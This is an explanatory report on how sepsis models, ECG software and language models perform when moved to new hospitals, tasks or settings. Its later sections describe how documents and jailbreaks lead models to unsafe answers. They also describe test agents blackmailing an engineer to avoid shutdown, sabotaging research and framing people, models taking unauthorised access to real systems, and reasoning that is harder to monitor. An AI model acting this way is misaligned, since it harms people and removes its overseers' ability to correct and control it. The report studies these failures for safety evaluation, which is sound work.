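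Local tuning may not explain all of this improvement, because version 2 is also a different kind of model and learned from a different definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues scored both versions against Sepsis-3, which gave version 2 an advantage because Epic had designed it to predict sepsis by that definition. Since all four sites had retrained version 2, the study couldn't show how it would have performed without retraining.

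*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. They ran the standard version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, without retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, it caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of its alarms were correct.

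About 3.3% of these stays involved sepsis, close to the rates at Emory and Michigan. The untuned model wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6% for the tuned model at Emory and 17% at Michigan. So the hospital seems to matter at least as much as the tuning, though the two studies chose patients' scores in slightly different ways. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers would have to run tuned and untuned copies of the model on the same patients. Tuttle and colleagues think tuning would probably have improved their results.

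Mass General Brigham's retrained model had an AUROC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had found at the three health systems where it developed version 2. Models usually perform worse outside the places where they were developed, and Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why this one did not.

Several differences between hospitals remained after retraining. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where more patients developed sepsis during long and complicated stays. Retraining can adjust the weight a model gives to a fast pulse or low blood pressure, but it doesn't change how closely a patient recovering from major surgery resembles one with sepsis.

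The same pattern appears within Mass General Brigham, where staff had trained one model for the whole group. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. It varied more between these departments than version 2's AUROC did between the four health systems. A hospital that validates such a model on all its patients together could easily overestimate how well it works in intensive care.

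Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour after arrival if the patient has no blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count, because they had no usable prediction. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the share of Michigan's cases caught at the same threshold falls from 60% to 42%. This count is harsh, since staff may have recognised many of these patients without the model, but it shows that the model's usefulness also depends on how fast a hospital's laboratory works.

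A higher AUROC didn't mean an earlier warning either. Among the cases the model caught, the median warning at Emory came 1.9 hours before patients met the definition, compared with 7.3 hours at Michigan. Staff at Emory could trust an alarm more but had less time to act on it.

### How the method changes the result

Changing the definition of sepsis can change a tool's measured accuracy about as much as changing the hospital. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions, for the same 198,494 visits, against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under one the CDC designed for tracking sepsis. That range of 0.09 is nearly as large as the 0.10 range across the four health systems. If a buyer sees an AUROC of 0.94 from one hospital and 0.85 from another, the difference may come from how each hospital defined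 sepsis.

The way researchers count predictions matters even more. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only one score per patient, usually the highest. Tuttle and colleagues got the AUROC of 0.86 by using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. They then checked each stay hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and only 4% of alarms were correct.

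They argue that the usual method makes the model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis often go home within hours, leaving little time for a false alarm. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result depends on how soon after an alarm sepsis must develop to count. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, or 21 to 35 to find one within 12 hours.

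Many hospitals spare their staff by muting further alarms for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, although they found it doesn't make the remaining alarms more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They think an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one just before the patient becomes septic. Two hospitals with the same software and similar patients could therefore get very different protection if only one of them mutes alarms.

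### An ECG tool that travelled better

Some products' performance varies less from one hospital to the next. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The Mayo Clinic and the company Anumana developed software that uses a 10-second ECG to predict whether an ultrasound scan would find a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat.

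Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested the software at hospitals in Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah. They locked the algorithm and its threshold beforehand, without local tuning. It detected 84.5% of patients with a low ejection fraction and correctly cleared 83.6% of the others. The figures for Mayo's own test patients had been 85.7% and 84.2% (FDA summary, 2023). Both measures were above 80% at all four outside sites, and the differences between sites were not statistically significant.

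One likely reason is that ECG machines produce much the same kind of signal everywhere. A sepsis model depends on which tests staff order, how quickly results arrive and how carefully nurses record them, all of which vary between hospitals. The outcome was also easier to define, because the researchers accepted only ejection fractions that each site had measured by one specified method.

Even so, quality checks rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 patients' recordings, mostly because of a filter setting on the ECG machines. Each site had supplied 4,000. The checks rejected 32 recordings (less than 1%) from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 1,283 (32%) from Montefiore in New York. If every rejection counts as an error, the software detected 76.5% of patients with the condition and cleared 72.7% of those without it, both below the study's target of 80%.

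A rejected recording is safer than a wrong answer, because the clinician knows there is no result and can arrange a scan. In effect, the quality checks keep the software within its operational design domain. But a hospital with the wrong filter setting would have to change its machines to get much benefit, and the headline accuracy figures would not show this.

The share of alarms that were correct was 30.5% overall, but it would again depend on how common the condition was. If the overall error rates applied at each hospital, the share would be about 23% at Montefiore, where 5.6% of patients had a low ejection fraction, and 36% at Beth Israel Deaconess, where 9.7% did.

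All the patients in the study had had an ultrasound scan in ordinary care, usually because a doctor had a reason to order one. The FDA cleared the software to help screen adults at risk of heart failure, including in primary care, where the condition may be rarer. Carter and colleagues mention an earlier test of the algorithm in a Russian population where only 0.6% of people had the condition. If the software's error rates stayed the same at that prevalence, 97% of alarms would be false. The software was also less accurate in people under 40 or over 80, and in those with a history of heart failure or a heart attack.

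Anumana paid for the study, and several of the researchers work for the company or could profit from the algorithm. Mayo had sole access to the data, and the company took no part in the analysis. Independent tests of similar tools have had broadly similar results. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, combined five external validations of such algorithms, including this one, and found that they detected 86% of patients with a low ejection fraction and correctly ruled it out in 79% of those without it.

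Heart software generally seems to lose a little accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a review of 40 studies in which the AUROC fell by an average of about two percentage points outside the original hospitals. Some algorithms had larger drops, including one for detecting heart attacks that fell from 0.91 to 0.85 when researchers tested it in Germany, though it still did better than clinicians there.

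### The range to expect at a new hospital

A sepsis model's average performance across other hospitals may be a poor guide to how well it will work at a new one. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913. The 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty in that average, was 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval, the range in which a comparable model's AUROC would likely fall in a new setting, was 0.660 to 0.983, or from not much better than guessing to almost perfect.

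The 34 studies behind this range covered different models, definitions and time limits as well as different hospitals, so a single product might vary less between hospitals. Version 2 of Epic's model did vary less across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But most of the 34 studies used old records, and many reused the same few public collections of patient data, so they covered fewer independent groups of patients than their number suggests. A hospital unlike those studied could fall outside the range.

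Local validation is a more practical way to address this uncertainty than waiting for more studies. Mass General Brigham and the Tufts hospitals where Tuttle and colleagues worked both ran the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. This takes staff time and delays any benefit, but it avoids exposing patients to a badly chosen threshold in the meantime.

### From accuracy to harm

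None of these multi-hospital studies measured whether patients were better or worse off, which also depends on what staff do after an alarm, such as repeating a blood test or giving antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. Michigan's model had the lowest AUROC of the four, but patients there may have been safer than those elsewhere if the nurses were better at telling true alarms from false ones.

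Accuracy is harder to measure when staff can see the alarms. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to do both, which can make a doubtful patient count as a case and the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though the sepsis rate at their sites didn't change noticeably after version 2 arrived. The definition also excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so the figures leave out some of the people a good alarm could have helped most.

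Silent tests avoid the first of these problems, but they can't show how the alarms would affect patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis software might save lives. In that study, a sepsis patient's odds of dying in the hospital were 44% lower after staff began to receive alerts. But the hospital identified its cases from billing codes, and staff watching more closely for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. That would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

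## Controlled tests: language models moved between tasks

When a sepsis model moves to another hospital, the patients, staff and laboratory all change at once. Researchers testing a language model can isolate a single change by giving it the same request twice and altering only one part of the surrounding context.

Developers sell general language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for use in many settings. A bank may connect a model to its files, a clinic may use it in another language, and a software company may let it run commands. But much of the safety training and testing has used short chats in which a person asks for something harmful and the model should refuse.

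### Adding documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and the model writes its answer from them. This reduces invented answers, so one might expect it to make a model safer too, at least if the documents are harmless.

At the financial data company Bloomberg, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested how retrieved documents affect the safety of language models' answers in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first with no documents and then with the five paragraphs from English Wikipedia that best matched each question. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with documents, and unsafe answers rose sharply. The share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of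 risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

Llama-3-8B gave 82% of its unsafe answers when the retrieved paragraphs contained no harmful answer, so dangerous documents were not the main cause. The model answered unsafely less often with safe paragraphs (7.9% of the time) than with unsafe ones (31.5%), but the paragraphs were safe for 94.7% of the questions.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information in a harmful way, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training has less effect on this task because summarising sources is so unlike the chats used in that training, but they left that explanation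 for others to test.

Gemma-7B seemed almost immune, partly because it did the task poorly. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it had received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the task well and was still the most robust model, giving unsafe answers 0.7% of the time when the paragraphs were safe.

The researchers also tried jailbreaks, which are strings of text designed to get past a model's safety training. Most of the strings that worked on Llama-3-8B in a plain chat failed once the model was given documents. A team that tested only the chat version would therefore have found attacks that rarely worked on the finished product and missed the plain questions that drew unsafe answers from it.

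A newer experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separates the effect of the documents' content from the effect of having documents at all. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. All the documents came from Wikipedia. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the specific dangerous information requested.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents without it | Unrelated documents |
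|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

A document that contained the answer was by far the greatest danger. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three other models judge how harmful the responses were. By those judgments, related documents without the answer left the rate of harmful responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral about the same or lower, raised Phi's slightly, and clearly raised Qwen's. Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given related ones, it noted that they lacked the information but still listed steps.

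Every model gave its safest answers when the documents were unrelated to the question, so a long input does not by itself undo safety training. However, the models had been told to answer only from the documents, and they often declined because the answer wasn't there. A model that refuses a question about explosives because its documents are about gardening may answer when somebody adds a document about explosives.

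Both experiments show that a safety score from plain chat does not carry over to a system with documents. Their results differ on how much harmless documents reduce safety, perhaps because they used different models and questions. Newer models have since replaced all 11 that An and colleagues tested. The 2026 experiment tested somewhat later models, but only small ones, and the researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Neither set of percentages is a reliable estimate for today's largest models.

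### A specialised field

In finance, a polite and accurate answer can still break the rules, for example by passing on a company's unpublished results or suggesting trades that would manipulate a share price. Many operators rely on guardrails, separate models that read each request or answer and flag the unsafe ones. Most guardrails look for general dangers such as violence, sexual content and criminal planning.

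*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four guardrails at Bloomberg, using 10,400 requests from people trying to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Trained annotators judged 5,898 of these requests unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag. Each guardrail ran first with its default instructions, then with instructions expanded to describe the risks in finance.

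| Guardrail | Unsafe requests caught, default | Ordinary questions flagged, default | Unsafe requests caught, expanded | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0% | 35% | 32.8% |

With expanded instructions, ShieldGemma caught the most unsafe requests, but it flagged ordinary questions almost as often and would have blocked about 213 of the 649. Even a much lower rate of false alarms can be too high if attacks are rare. Gehrmann and colleagues calculate that if one request in 10,000 is malicious, a guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of requests would block about 100 harmless ones for each malicious one.

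Some of the misses are unsurprising, because nobody had built these guardrails to recognise insider information or questions unrelated to finance. But the guardrails also did badly on dangers they were built to detect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.94 on its developer's own test, where 1 means catching every case with no false alarms. It scored 0.34 on requests in the financial data about violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. The two tests define these dangers somewhat differently, though Gehrmann and colleagues think this explains little of the drop.

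The list of financial risks was Bloomberg's own, and another firm might need a different one, since advice to buy a particular share may be forbidden in one product and the purpose of another. These guardrails are no longer new, but choosing among general ones was still a problem in the 2026 retrieval experiment, in which a smaller version of ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers to questions about fraud and scams. Another guardrail, WildGuard, flagged 16.2% of the same answers. ShieldGemma was more sensitive than WildGuard to chemical weapons, so an operator's choice of guardrail affects which dangers the system will tend to miss.

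### Another language

Gehrmann and colleagues point out that safety tests of chatbots tend to assume an adult typing in English in a Western country. The retrieval experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used only English. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) tests models on finance in Chinese as well as English. Its 1,881 items come from real cases and cover 11 types of financial crime and three kinds of ethical violation. A developer can use it to check whether a model that refuses to help with fraud in English also refuses in Chinese.

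If a model did worse in Chinese, the language might not be the only reason. Fraud cases from China and the United States may involve different schemes and laws, so one set of questions may be harder to recognise as criminal. Researchers can remove this difference by translating every question, so that they test the model on the same crimes in both languages. But a bank's customers in Shanghai will not send it translated American questions, so the bank also needs to compare results on the original questions from each country. It would have to test its guardrail in Chinese too, because a guardrail can fail in a language that the model handles well.

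### From answering to acting

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails or run programs. In one widely discussed test, an agent has access to a fictional company's emails, which show that an engineer plans to shut the agent down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the agent blackmails the engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

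*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer report on the same research, attributes the bad behaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough when people mostly used models to chat, but it did not prepare the models to act on their own. The researchers also considered whether later stages of training were encouraging the bad behaviour, but rejected this explanation because misbehaviour fell during those stages.

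In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and varied only the name of the AI in the scenario. The model misbehaved less when that AI was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the character it had learned to play.

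The researchers also found that a small change to the training helped. They added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary chats about harmful requests. The tools were of no use for the requests, and the model never had to act, but its behaviour on the tests with tools still improved noticeably faster.

Other developers' models have shown a similar gap. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which 16 agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote and 30.4% for the safety of what they did. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the name, because the writing and acting tasks were different and one set may have been harder.

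Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score by May 2026. But other problems appeared when newer models used tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

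The models in these incidents were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often the versions customers use would behave this way. But Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models' own tendencies, including a willingness to take harmful actions while pursuing a narrow task, which a perfect score on the blackmail test had not ruled out.

### Whether safety training carries over

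Training a model on cases like a test it failed may only partly fix the problem. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses that showed good behaviour. This training reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%.

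They then produced new responses to the same kind of dilemma, instructing the model to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removed that instruction before training. The model did the right thing in both sets of responses, but in the new set it also explained why. Training on the new set cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%.

A very different set of training data worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It consisted of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, so the model has no tools and no decision of its own to make. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this revision, misbehaviour was 19%, so the subject of the chats had little effect without the careful reasoning in the revised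 answers.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test brought no improvement on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released product, shows the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

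These results suggest that it is risky to train on a test and then use the same test as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved benchmark scores for ten kinds of failure. This is useful progress, but a better score on the target benchmark does not by itself show whether the improvement is general or narrow.

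Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey and Kutasov's team hold similar views. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most direct kind of training carried over badly, and they warned that their methods might not keep working as models became more capable. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments on older, mid-sized and small models. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement in a post about research priorities. It has less detailed support, but it draws on experience with newer models. An operator would be wise to assume that safety training has not carried over to a new task until somebody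 has tested it there.

### Confining a general model

Because safety training may not carry over to new tasks, an operator can try to restrict a model to the tasks it was tested on. This would give a general model something like an operational design domain.

#### Refusing off-topic requests

The simplest method is to tell the model which subjects it may discuss, or to add a guardrail that blocks the others. Bloomberg's list of financial risks includes irrelevance so that off-topic subjects can be blocked. In the Bloomberg test, when the guardrails' instructions were expanded to cover the whole list, the guardrails blocked between 0% and 32.8% of ordinary questions, depending on the guardrail. The one that blocked none also missed nearly everything it was meant to catch. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because a user may find wording that gets around it.

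#### Formal bounds on answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a method that does come with a guarantee. They add a second, much smaller model, the guide, and train it only on text from the permitted subject. For a medical chatbot, the guide would have read medical questions and answers and nothing else. The system then works as follows:

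1. The general model proposes an answer.
2. The guide calculates how probable that answer is as a piece of medical text. It never sees the user's request.
3. If the general model finds the answer far more probable than the guide does, the system rejects it.
4. The general model may try again, up to a fixed number of times, after which the system refuses.

The guarantee is a limit on the probability that the system will give a particular answer y to any request x:

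probability of y given x ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

Here T is the number of tries, N is the length of the answer y in tokens (words or parts of words), G(y) is the probability the guide assigns to y, and k sets how strict the system is. The bound holds because the system accepts y only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The chance of producing and accepting y is therefore at most that figure on one try, and at most T times that figure over T tries. An attacker can't alter G(y) by changing the request, because the guide doesn't receive the request.

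Suppose k is 5, the system gets one try, and an answer about tax fraud is 20 tokens long. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, then G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the limit is about 10⁻³⁰, so the system will almost never give that answer. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1 in 20, the limit is above 1 and restricts nothing.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with Llama-3-8B, which newer models have since replaced. To hold every unwanted answer in their test set to a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, the system had to reject 15% of good medical answers. The model's score on a standard medical test fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when a question counted as correct only if the system also accepted the right answer. At a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

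The looser limit, 1 in 100,000, is less strict than it may sound. A service that handles 10 requests a second receives 864,000 a day. If all of them were attacks aimed at the same unwanted answer, the limit would still allow that answer about nine times a day. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a billion different unwanted answers, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, could together have a probability of 10%.

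The method checks whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is correct. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that is allowed to say "Once a year" because that is a reasonable answer about tax returns, but could then say the same to someone who asks how often to shower. A medical guide may accept a wrong dose as readily as the right one, so a clinic would still need other protection against bad medical advice.

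#### Checks on where an agent may act

A chatbot often cannot tell who is asking or why, but an agent can observe more of its setting, such as which room a robot is in or which account a program has opened. Bensalem and colleagues propose using this information in three separate checks. In their example, a language model directs a care robot. A carer asks the robot to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., offer water if needed, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

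The first check compares the robot's plan with the carer's instructions and the home's rules, before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second uses sensors to decide whether current conditions are within the operational design domain, and how much freedom the robot should have. It removes a visit to a room that is closed for a medical procedure, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The third controls the robot's movements as it goes. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

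Their domain includes who has authorised the task, which areas are restricted and what privacy requires, as well as the usual road, light and weather conditions. That makes it better suited to offices and care homes, but somebody has to turn these conditions into rules that a machine can check.

Bensalem and colleagues only sketch this design, and how often the robot would wrongly refuse safe tasks would depend on the building and the rules. Each added check can increase these refusals. If each of the three checks wrongly blocked 5% of safe plans, and no two blocked the same plan, the robot would refuse 15% of the tasks it could have done safely. Refusals can also cause harm in a care home, where a resident may go without water if the robot skips their room and no person takes over.

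### What a controlled test can settle

A controlled test keeps the model and the questions the same, so it can show that a change in the surroundings altered the model's behaviour. Accident reports and fleet records rarely allow such a firm conclusion. However, researchers sometimes change two things at once. In both retrieval experiments, the models received new instructions along with the documents, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

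The results also depend on which system judges the answers. In the 2026 retrieval experiment, three guardrails labelled 14%, 17% and 20% of the same answers unsafe, and they often disagreed about which ones. The overall trends were similar under all three. Comparing results within one experiment is therefore more reliable than comparing percentages across experiments.

These experiments measure how often a model gives unsafe answers to harmful questions, not how much harm those answers cause. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With the figures for Llama-3-8B, adding documents would raise the number of unsafe answers from about 3 to 92. How much damage those 92 answers do depends on who receives them and what else that person can find. Some of the dangerous information in these experiments was already on Wikipedia.

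Finding out why a model behaved differently in a new setting may also become harder. Researchers often look for clues in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Operators can still measure the behaviour itself. For example, a bank can ask a model the same few hundred harmful and ordinary questions with and without the bank's own documents, tools and guardrails, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

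## Cost: one system for every use, or one for each

A bank that repeats its tests for every new model, language and set of documents has to pay for each round. The number of rounds depends on whether developers built one system for every use, a separate system for each use, or a shared base that each operator adapts. That choice also affects how useful the system is and how much work it takes to maintain.

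### How much evidence a safety claim needs

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail later. Let p be the chance that it fails in one trial, which could be a mile of driving or one patient. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

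(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, a hospital that sees no serious error in 300 patients can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs 3,000 patients without a serious error.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

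Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would complete 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and a car exactly as safe as human drivers would do so 5% of the time. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

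These totals treat all miles as alike. Suppose a company divides its 275 million miles equally among ten settings, such as freeways at night or city streets in snow, and nobody dies. It has shown that the average death rate over that mix is no higher than the human rate. But with only 27.5 million miles in each setting, it has shown only that the death rate in any one of them is no more than ten times the human rate. Meeting the original standard in each setting would take 2.75 billion miles, or about 125 years for the same hundred cars. If snow accounts for 1% of a fleet's ordinary driving, the fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles to collect 275 million in snow.

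Clinical tools have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 20 hospitals can pool their results, 3,000 patients in total are enough to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000. If the hospitals differ too much to pool results, they need 3,000 patients each, or 60,000 in total.

### When less evidence is enough

Different assumptions can make the calculated total much smaller. Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who accepts the conclusion when the only evidence is accident-free mileage. Strigini adds that the method assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

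Applied strictly, that second condition would require a company to start counting again after every software update. In practice, engineers may argue that an update affects only part of the system and keep most of the earlier evidence. They need a strong argument, because updates can have unintended effects. The update that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses was meant to improve the cars' predictions.

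A company can also count injuries or crashes, which are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles and reported crashes at 190, so a clean record would need only about 3.9 million miles with no injuries, or 1.6 million with no crashes. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, which is plenty for comparing injuries. But drawing conclusions about deaths from these figures requires assuming that a car with fewer injury crashes also has fewer fatal ones, which might not be true of a car that brakes well in traffic but occasionally fails to see a truck across a freeway.

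Lowering the required confidence also reduces the number of miles needed. At 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

Other kinds of evidence can replace much of the driving. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, the RAND report's alternatives include simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling and scenario tests. If cars meet a certain dangerous situation once in 100,000 miles, staging it 3,000 times on a test track gives as many encounters as 300 million miles of ordinary driving. Staged tests work only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and only if they are realistic.

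The true requirement can be higher than the estimate, which assumes that trials are independent. Cars with the same software may all fail in the same flood, so a thousand cars driving through one dry week provide less evidence about floods than their mileage suggests.

Waiting for proof of safety also has drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma: cars that reach the road early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash caused by unready technology could turn the public against the whole industry. It may also be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

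### The cost of breadth

A system for every use has to be cautious enough for the most dangerous one. If the maker of the invented detector sold only the sensitive version, and not the balanced one, the clinics that see patients every six months would get 240 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 80. They would miss 4 ill patients instead of 20, but the total harm would be 44% higher because a miss does relatively little damage at these clinics.

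Language models show a similar effect. In Bloomberg's finance test, the guardrail that caught the most unsafe requests also flagged about a third of ordinary business questions. An operator whose users ask only about share prices gains little from such a guardrail and loses answers its users need, although a developer serving the general public might accept that loss to catch more unsafe requests.

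Building one system for many settings can also make it less safe in some of them. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by doing better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A model trained on records from 50 city hospitals and one rural clinic may therefore be least accurate at the clinic, because the clinic's small share of the records has little effect on the average error.

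Some requirements conflict in ways that extra caution can't resolve. A single robot that had to keep its distance from people in a factory but work close to them in a care home would need to tell which building it was in, and its makers would have to test both modes and the switch between them.

### The cost of narrowness

Building a separate system for each use avoids these compromises, but much of the work must be repeated each time. The National Academies report lists eight basic steps in a functional safety assessment, from identifying hazards to maintenance and certification. Some results carry over to a new use, but the hazards usually have to be reviewed, and the new sector may have its own safety standard in addition to the general ones.

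Trials are one of the larger expenses. The study behind LumineticsCore tested one program for one disease with one camera, using results from 819 patients. A company with separate programs for ten eye diseases might need ten studies of that size, with more than 8,000 patients in total, unless the same patients could take part in several.

Local validation also takes many patients, especially where the condition is rare. If a sepsis model catches about 60% of cases, a hospital needs about 370 cases to measure that share to within 5 percentage points. At the Oregon hospital in the multi-hospital study, where 6.4% of visits involved sepsis, collecting that many cases would take about 5,800 visits. At MetroHealth, where 1.8% of visits did, it would take more than 20,000.

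Training a model takes even more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits to retrain its sepsis model. A small hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need 25 years to collect that many, and its treatments and patients would change in that time. For such a hospital, a model built only from its own records could be less safe than a general one.

A person or program also has to send each case to the right system. Suppose 20 narrow systems each make an error in 0.5% of the cases meant for them, but 2% of cases go to the wrong system, which usually gets them wrong. Most of the errors would then come from the sorting. The National Academies report warns that a program that does the sorting may itself depend on machine learning and make mistakes. For example, a car that uses a camera to check for fog may fail to detect it.

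### Whether specialised medical tools are safer

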